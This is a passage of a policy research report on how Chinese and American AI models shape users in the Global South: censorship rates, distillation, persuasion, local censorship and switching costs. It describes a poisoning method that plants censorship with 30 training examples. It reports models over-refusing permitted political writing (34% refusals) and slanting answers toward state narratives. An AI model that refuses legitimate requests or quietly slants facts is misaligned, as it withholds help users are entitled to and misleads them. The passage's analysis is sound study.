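| Llama (Meta) | 4 | 5.8% |

Of the four Japanese models, two never refused, one refused 11% of the time, and one refused 35.7% of the time, close to the Chinese average. The three companies that made them had trained all four further on Japanese text, and Ito and Takaguchi could not work out why this removed the refusals in only two.

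These figures could be too high or too low. Ito and Takaguchi counted stock phrases such as "I cannot answer", which misses slanted answers. One Japanese model, for instance, answered a question about Taiwan by calling the island an inseparable part of China. Counting refusals may also work less well for newer models. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and the newest Chinese one refused only 0.1% of prompts, a lower rate than any non-Chinese model.

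However, Japanese users rarely write in Chinese, and the language of a question can affect the answer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when the same questions were in Chinese. Some of Ito and Takaguchi's questions also asked for help with spreading false information, which a model might refuse for ordinary safety reasons. One version of Llama 2 refused 21% of them.

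The same researchers, Ito and Takaguchi, later tested Southeast Asian models built on Qwen in *Political Features of Qwen-Derived Large Language Models*. They report that the original Qwen followed official Chinese narratives most closely, and that several of the adapted models did so less. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on African models, though there is an anecdotal report that Uganda's Sunflower gave some answers favourable to Beijing. Researchers have paid even less attention to whether Latam-GPT keeps American values from Llama.

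### Removing censorship on purpose

The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and released the result as R1-1776. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) tested the retrained model on 10,030 questions that the original R1 had censored, and R1-1776 refused none of them.

R1-1776's answers were not always accurate, however. Naseh and colleagues compared 600 of them with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. One OpenAI model judged the original more accurate in 58% of cases, and another in 62.5%. AI judges make mistakes too, but a model trained to answer every political question can still make things up. R1-1776, for example, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

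*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes from R1 that censorship is more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but that it isn't permanent. A company that can afford to retrain R1 can remove much of it.

### Learning from another model's answers

Developers can also pass on a trait through distillation, or training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers. Two experiments from 2026 produced conflicting results on whether this transfers Chinese censorship.

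Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a small Llama model on Qwen 3.5's answers to about 20,000 ordinary prompts. A filter flagged only four for touching on sensitive Chinese subjects, and Conmy removed them. The trained model's answers still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, compared with 1% for Llama before this training and 44% for Qwen. Adding 660 honest answers about China, generated by Google's Gemma, to the training data cut the figure to about 5%.

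The San Francisco company CTGT got the opposite result when it trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the retrained model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship on 152 pairs of test prompts. For example, DeepSeek's answer to a question about camps in Xinjiang was that there was no evidence of them, while the retrained model's answer was that there was. CTGT sells distilled models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

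*Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a post by the CTGT team, says its training data contained nothing sensitive about China. That can't fully explain the difference in results, because Conmy's data contained almost nothing sensitive about China either. CTGT's data concentrated on finance, whereas Conmy's covered general subjects and may have included other political material. CTGT's student model had also been through OpenAI's post-training, while Conmy's had only been trained on bulk text. Developers therefore probably take less risk when they train a finished American model on Qwen's answers than when they use those answers to first teach a new model to converse.

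### Two models with government support

Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some built on Chinese models, and found some official Chinese messaging in every company's models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded their China Media Project report, *Guided Intelligence*. The work was qualitative, and the team usually asked each question three times, so the examples show that the problem exists but not how often a user would encounter it.

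One example is a Qwen-based model from Abeja, a Japanese company with about $650,000 in government grants. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model listed the allegations alongside official denials. One of its answers also described the model as developed by Alibaba and inclined to support the Chinese government's position.

NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims, runs on DeepSeek's V3. When testers asked it in English about Taiwan's history "as its own country", it gave a balanced answer. When they mistyped "its" as "it's", it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times. In Malay and Indonesian, it described China's international reputation only in positive terms. The developer had added material from Islamic scholars across Southeast Asia, but this evidently didn't replace what DeepSeek's model had learned about China.

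### What people ask chatbots

The largest study of chatbot use covers 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. *What ChatGPT Users Want* lists the main categories as practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%). None of these categories separates politics from other subjects. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* ranks 144 countries by messages per person, but this doesn't show what Kenyans or Peruvians ask.

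*Analysis of ChatGPT Usage Patterns and User Demographics* (eDiscovery Today, 2025) reports that 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, or about 25 messages per user per week. If one message in 100 were about politics, the average user would send about one a month. If one in 1,000 touched on a subject that Beijing censors, the average user would send one about every nine months.

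The Kenyan farmer from the earlier example could use his adviser, which is built on a Chinese model, for years without asking about Taiwan. But his niece Achieng might ask her American chatbot for help with an essay every week, so any effect on her writing has many more chances to appear.

### Indian writers with an American assistant

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States through an online research platform. Everyone wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, plus a short email in English asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get suggestions from GPT-4o. When these writers paused, the model offered up to ten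 words, which they could accept with one key.

Indians with AI suggestions finished their essays 35% faster than Indians without them, and Americans saw a 30% gain. But Indians accepted more suggestions and gained less speed from each one. About 53% of the text in the Indians' essays came from the AI, compared with 42% for the Americans.

The two groups' essays also became more alike. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. To see which group had moved, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays written with AI in one country with unaided essays from the other. Both groups moved slightly towards the other's unaided style, the Indians by 0.22 standard deviations and the Americans by 0.12.

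The researchers also trained software to predict a writer's country. It was correct for 90.6% of essays written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the leave email, which mentioned no festivals or dishes, accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The AI suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, so better grammar does not explain the change.

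Indians writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those using AI wrote more about family gatherings and gifts. Descriptions of biryani written with AI left out regional recipes and mentioned "rich flavors and spices" instead. It is less certain that AI changed what people chose to write about. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

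The experiment took place in a single session and measured text people wrote while the suggestions were on, so it can't show whether they would write differently the next day. It also didn't test a Chinese or Indian model. Since Chinese models answer moral questions much as Americans do, Qwen might push Indian writers in the same direction. And people who accept a phrase to finish a paid task sooner haven't necessarily changed what they value.

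### Can a chatbot change political opinions?

A chatbot instructed to persuade people can change their opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 people in Britain, who rated their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation. GPT-4o moved opinions about 3 percentage points (41%) more in conversation than with a single written message. After a month, 36–42% of the conversations' effect remained.

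*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found a larger effect that mostly disappeared. Immediately after the conversation, AI had moved opinions by 12.9 points, compared with 7.3 for skilled human persuaders. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate test, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new charity donation about four and a half months later.

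Chatbots can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so a small change of opinion doesn't rule out an effect on behaviour.

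The researchers had instructed all of these chatbots to argue for a position, which should produce a larger effect per conversation than an unprompted slant in an answer to a student's question. Agarwal and colleagues cite a closer parallel, an experiment by Jakesch and others in which a writing assistant with a built-in slant shifted its users' views. But people in the Global South may use the same chatbot for years, and a study of one conversation can't measure the effect of that.

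### How many people could this affect?

By a rough estimate, 480 million working-age people in the Global South outside China use AI. About 5.3 billion people worldwide are of working age, and about four fifths of them, or 4.2 billion, live in the Global South as Microsoft defines it. Of those, 16.2% use AI, which makes 680 million users, including about 200 million in China.

The table assumes that shares of chatbot website visits in August 2025 match shares of users, and that every user sends 25 messages a week. The 1% for politics is a guess, and the 28% is the share of ChatGPT conversations about writing.

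| | Chinese political messaging | American writing style |
|---|---|---|
| AI users in the South outside China | 480 million | 480 million |
| Share on models from that country | 6% | 93% |
| Users of those models | 29 million | 446 million |
| Share of messages where the trait could show | 1% | 28% |
| Such messages per week | 7 million | 3.1 billion |

If a quarter of Chinese chatbots' political answers repeated Beijing's messaging, which is about the rate CEIAS found in English on its ten worst topics, an average user would get one such answer every four months. Even if the Chinese share were three times as high, only 86 million people would use these chatbots.

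Only about a billion people use AI worldwide, so the claim that default models shape billions of people is false today if it refers to direct users. The estimate of 480 million leaves out some people who use AI inside other products, such as the farm adviser or Meta's assistant in WhatsApp, but doubling it would still give less than a billion. The claim could become true if AI use keeps growing, or if it includes everyone who reads text that AI helped write. However, reading such text is a much weaker form of exposure, and none of the experiments above measured its effect.

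### Who can change a model's behaviour locally

Developers have the most control over closed models. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) gives rules for adapting the company's models to particular countries. Local versions may change language and tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell users what type of information is missing and why. The paper also describes a trial version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum.

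On the day OpenAI published these rules, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates' government. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI's ban on uses such as persecution and mass surveillance covers every version of its models, but its promises about balance and disclosure apply to products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version for government staff.

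The company that hosts an open-weight model can change the model's answers without changing its weights. Colville and colleagues found that the downloadable version of Kimi K2 Thinking repeated official positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom, while Moonshot's own international chatbot, which can search the web, gave balanced answers. On some other questions, the chatbot began to answer from foreign sources and then replaced the text with a refusal. The model a start-up downloads therefore behaves differently from the chatbot on Moonshot's website.

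An app's developer can give the model instructions, supply documents or fine-tune it. A Kenyan farming app that answers only from approved leaflets is unlikely to produce political content. A general chatbot for schools is much more likely to, and its developer may not know which topics about China to test.

A government can set conditions for all of them through laws and contracts. If it pays for the model, it can also choose the training examples.

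### When the local influence is censorship

Adding censorship takes little effort. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 training examples for a Qwen model, which then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so a buyer who checked only those would not have noticed. Osmonbekov describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers trained Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model's answers were friendlier to Beijing than the original's nearly 80% of the time. Another government could do the same with its own news agency's articles.

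There are already signs of this outside China. Colville and colleagues report that in early 2025, Indian companies' models based on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Modi's democratic record. They also tested a Qwen-based model from an Emirati university. In English, it described abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. They don't establish whether either government asked for these responses.

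Speech laws can also affect people who live far from the country that made them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested ten models, nine of them American, from an internet address in Australia. The board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, asked for material criticising the authorities in ten countries. The board's *An Export We Don’t Want* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish such criticism and 14% of those about freer countries.

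Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Saudi Arabia's crown prince but wrote all five about Donald Trump. It could therefore refuse to help a Kenyan campaigning over the treatment of migrant workers in Saudi Arabia, though no Kenyan law requires it to. Two other American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests for political material, so a developer can avoid the problem by using one of them.

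Foreign influence and local censorship can also occur in the same product. NurAI defends China's record in Xinjiang, and when asked in Malay how a gay user could protect their rights, it recommended repentance. Some Malaysians would see that advice as finally reflecting their values, but a foreign chatbot might have served the user better.

Where the government already restricts speech, local censorship is probably the more serious risk for most adults. They can compare a foreign chatbot's answer with another company's, but a government can require its own version in schools and offices and block the alternatives. In a country with a free press and several chatbots, local control is less dangerous and may correct foreign errors.

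Colville and colleagues want the European Union to require companies to disclose which base model they use. If Kenya or Malaysia adopted the same rule, a ministry there would know which subjects to test before buying. The rule would not reveal what the ministry itself had asked the developer to remove. That would require a disclosure rule like OpenAI's that also covered versions made for governments.

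## How hard is it to switch to another country's models?

Replacing the AI model itself is often quick and cheap. Most of the time and money goes into changing what adopters have built around it, such as tested prompts, staff habits and contracts. A ministry may therefore need more than a year to make a switch that a student can make in minutes.

### What four kinds of adopter have to redo

Achieng, the Kenyan student from the earlier example, could replace her American tutor with DeepSeek's free app this evening. She would lose what the old chatbot had stored about her, such as the topics she finds hard, but she could paste in an old conversation and continue it. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested such handovers with nine models by having one model answer the last turn of a conversation that another had started. The largest drop in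 score was about four points out of 100, when DeepSeek's V3.2 took over from a small OpenAI model. Some handovers improved the answers.

A firm that uses an API has to switch models regularly even if it is satisfied, because suppliers retire old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, an American company that sells software to call centres, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint has to make such a replacement about every 12 months. The team tested eleven candidates and dropped two from OpenAI because they couldn't reliably produce the output format the software needed. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt.

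Qwen then scored about 10 percentage points higher than the old Claude model on Verint's own test questions, although the sample was so small that the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 16 points. It also cost less and was the only finalist available in all the foreign regions Verint needed. Verint made it the main replacement and chose Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for work that involves files. The team spent most of its effort on testing, including grading 146 answers by hand to find out how far it could trust automatic marking. The prompt written for Claude needed little change, and three ways of tailoring it to Nova brought no clear improvement.

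Prompts written for one model don't always work well on another. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that prompts in Tursio, a commercial application, grew from a few lines to a page during a move from older to newer OpenAI models. A firm may therefore have to rewrite its prompts even if it stays with the same supplier.

The start-up behind the farm adviser would have to fine-tune again, because its changes to Qwen's weights won't work on another base model. It could still use the same leaflets and test questions. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, did something similar in 2026 with SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT* describes a May version built on a Chinese model. In September, AI Singapore released a version built on Nemotron 3, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, and trained it with examples from the same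 collection.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) gives the computing time for that second version. The larger model, with 120 billion weights, needed 187 hours of further training on 32 Nvidia H200 chips, then a day of post-training on about 112. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier for a rented chip, this would cost roughly $22,000, and training the smaller model would cost about $11,000. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or the collection of text, which probably cost more. A small team could spend far less. Sunbird's continued training of its larger Sunflower model took eight hours on eight chips, which would cost about $160 at the same rate.

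A new base model can work poorly for some languages. Nemotron's tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as SEA-LION's previous tokenizer did, so using the model in those languages costs more. After training, the larger model's Tamil score on AI Singapore's own benchmark rose from 22 to 56, still well below its Indonesian score of 73.

The best-documented case of a government office switching models is the Pentagon, though it is far richer and more secretive than a Kenyan county government. In February 2026, President Trump said he would shut Anthropic out of the federal government after a dispute over military uses of its technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase that technology out (Ma, 2026). Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model the military had approved for its classified networks, according to Air Force Times (2026). Scientific American's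 *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that replacing the model on such a network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Parameter reports that Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, estimated that certifying replacements as secure could take 12 to 18 months, at least twice as long as the Pentagon had.

The Kenyan county's clerks get their AI assistant as part of the county's contract for email and documents. The county could pay for a second assistant and ignore the first. To leave the supplier, it would probably have to wait for the contract to end, and then move years of files and retrain everyone. India's move to Zoho's email shows that a determined government can do this. The supplier can replace the model inside the assistant at any time, so the bundle ties the county more to the company than to any one model.

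| Adopter | Main work | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot user | Rebuilding saved history and habits | Minutes to install another app |
| Firm using an API | Testing, and sometimes rewriting prompts | About once a year at Verint, whether it wants to or not |
| Team with a fine-tuned open-weight model | Training and testing again | About $160 to $22,000 in chip rental for the cases above |
| Ministry with a bundled system | Contracts, security approval, moving files and retraining staff | 12 to 18 months for approval alone, by one estimate for the Pentagon |

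### The comparison with telecoms

Sharma expects switching to get harder, because something similar happened with telephone networks. Chinese state lenders gave Huawei's customers credit to buy its base stations and routers. A Samsung executive told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the terms. In 2006 ZTE, China's other big equipment maker, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of such credit to build a national network, without asking it to liberalise its economy. Ethiopia accepted, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

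However, the government had awarded huge contracts without competition and faced a decade of repayments. It had also lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and a rival, Huawei, which is also Chinese.

The US effort to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks shows how expensive it can be to switch late. Congress first provided $1.9 billion, but approved costs grew to $4.98 billion and Congress had to provide another $3 billion. After six years, the work is still unfinished. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of China spying through a Huawei backdoor, and argues that China's power came from customers' dependence on the equipment.

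Some of this is happening again with AI. Huawei has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, and Zhipu pitches "sovereign AI agents" to governments in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud. Telecoms customers got cheap credit to buy expensive equipment, whereas AI adopters get a free model and pay for the machines. But a government that borrowed to fill a data centre with Huawei chips would be in much the same position as Ethiopia, because it would still owe the money and own the chips whichever model it ran.

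An AI model itself is easier to replace than a mobile network. Replacing a network means sending crews to thousands of towers, while a developer can download a second model in an afternoon and run it alongside the first until testing is finished. American deadlines reflect this difference. The annual defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models, although the Pentagon probably had few to remove.

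There is also some evidence that customers can use Chinese infrastructure without using Chinese models. In Indonesia, a reseller of Huawei's cloud told The Wire China that it had signed up 60 to 80 clients, but only ten had shown interest in AI models. Alibaba offered an Indonesian researcher free training and tokens for Qwen, but he found that students at ten universities mainly used ChatGPT. These are only two accounts, but they are consistent with Pakistan's experience with Chinese-owned networks.

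### How quickly defaults have changed

The lead in open-weight models has passed from Europe to the United States and then to China since 2023, so a default model is easier to dislodge than a telephone network. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's Llama. By September 2025, Qwen had overtaken Llama in total downloads. The lead could move again. *Open-Source Speed Demon* calls the larger Nemotron 3 model, which AI Singapore adopted, the first American open-weight leader since Llama 4.

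Firms that pay for APIs also try new models readily. Fradkin (2025) found that use of a new model rises fast and levels off within weeks, and that many apps use several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of firms using several models grew over time, but most still did most of their work with one. Firms seem to use the others more as experiments than as permanent backups.

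The download figures mostly record choices for new projects. A developer who picks Qwen today may not have switched from another model, and an app built on Llama in 2024 may still be running on it. The turnover therefore shows that developers starting new projects readily choose something other than the old default, but it is weaker evidence that existing users can switch easily. The Verint and SEA-LION cases are more useful for judging that.

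Chatbots are the easiest product to leave, yet American services kept their huge lead after DeepSeek's R1 gave people a free alternative, so ease of switching alone does not make people switch.

### How SEA-LION uses both countries' models

Singapore's SEA-LION project has repeatedly changed its base models. Singapore is a rich country, but SEA-LION covers languages spoken in Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and other parts of the Global South.

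| Release | Date | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| v3 | By April 2025 | Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google) |
| v4 | From August 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google), Qwen 3 (Alibaba) and Apertus (Swiss universities) |
| v4.5 | May 2026 | Qwen 3.6 (Alibaba) and Gemma 4 (Google) |
| v4.8 | September 2026 | Nemotron 3 (Nvidia) |
| v5 | November 2026 | Qwen (Alibaba), Nemotron (Nvidia) and Gemma (Google) |

The v5 entry is less certain than the others because it comes from an automated catalogue, LLM Reference's *SEA-LION Models by AI Singapore*. The programme has built on both Gemma and Qwen. It released a Gemma version in August 2025, and that November TechNode (2025) reported that it had moved from Meta's models to Qwen, which sounded like a switch to Chinese models. The following May, Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced new Qwen and Gemma versions together.

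AI Singapore has built versions of SEA-LION v4 on both Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, which its head of partnerships calls a "multi-architectural strategy" in Thian's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. If Alibaba closed its next model or the US government restricted Chinese models, the programme would already have the Gemma version and staff who knew how to train it. Suppliers also have a reason to help. Alibaba gave technical support for the Qwen version, and Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes how the team used Google's cloud to train the Gemma version.

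Maintaining versions of a model on more than one base is expensive because each base needs its own training. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that the Gemma version of SEA-LION v4 was trained on about 500 billion tokens in 11 languages, and the Qwen version on about 100 billion in seven. Sunbird's Qwen and Gemma versions show that a team its size can maintain a few small models this way, but it could hardly maintain a dozen large ones. A cheaper precaution is to keep the training examples and tests in a form that works with any base.

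Having a copy of the weights also gives a team more time to switch models. Nvidia set 2 October 2026 as the end date for its hosted API for Nemotron 3 Super, weeks after AI Singapore finished adapting that model, but AI Singapore could keep using its own version.

Some companies hedge by using models from different countries for different tasks. The Singaporean start-up Alteredverse writes its software with Claude and uses Qwen for characters in virtual worlds. Its founder told The Wire China that about half of Singapore's AI developers test both Chinese and Western models, while the rest use only Western ones.

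### What could make a default last

Chips could tie users to a country more firmly than models do. A model needs software that turns its calculations into instructions for a particular chip, and developers have spent years writing such software for Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in an unusual number format that it said was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026.

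Sharma thinks the aim is for countries that adopt Chinese models to use Chinese hardware too. If engineers in Cairo or Karachi wrote their software for Huawei's chips, they would have to rewrite some of it to move to Nvidia's, and American models might run poorly on the machines they already had. So far, Chinese models don't tie users closely to Chinese chips, because adapting one to American chips takes days. Nvidia has a similar incentive, since countries that adopt its Nemotron models may buy more of its chips.

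Stored history could make chatbots harder to leave. A tutor with a record of a student's mistakes over three years is more useful than a new one, even if the new one is slightly better at chemistry. The obstacle to moving that history is more commercial than technical. *Don't Start Over* (2026) moved personalised prompts, which adapt a model to an individual user, through a chain of small open-weight models including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with only a minor loss and without retraining on the users' original data. But a chatbot company has little reason to give such a profile to a competitor.

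Agents may be harder to switch than chatbots. An agent that pays a ministry's invoices needs passwords, spending limits and connections to the accounting system, and auditors have to approve all of them. If one provider supplies the model and manages those connections, changing the model means repeating much of that work. Small differences in behaviour also matter more, because a badly formatted answer that a clerk would correct can stop an automatic payment. Two of Verint's eleven candidates failed only because of formatting.

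### Signs that switching is getting harder

Sharma suggests watching whether Southeast Asian projects stop mixing base models. If SEA-LION built its next two or three releases only on Qwen, and other regional projects did the same, that would probably mean leaving Qwen had become harder. A single Qwen-only release would mean little, just as the Nemotron-only release in September did not end the use of Qwen.

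One indicator of how hard switching will be is how long new DeepSeek or Qwen models take to run well on Nvidia hardware. A delay of months would give owners of Huawei chips an advantage and make hardware part of the choice of model. Another indicator is whether government tenders let the buyer change the model while keeping its records, agent settings and the rest of the system. A third is whether chatbot users can transfer saved memories between companies, which would weaken the hold of whichever chatbot a student opened first.
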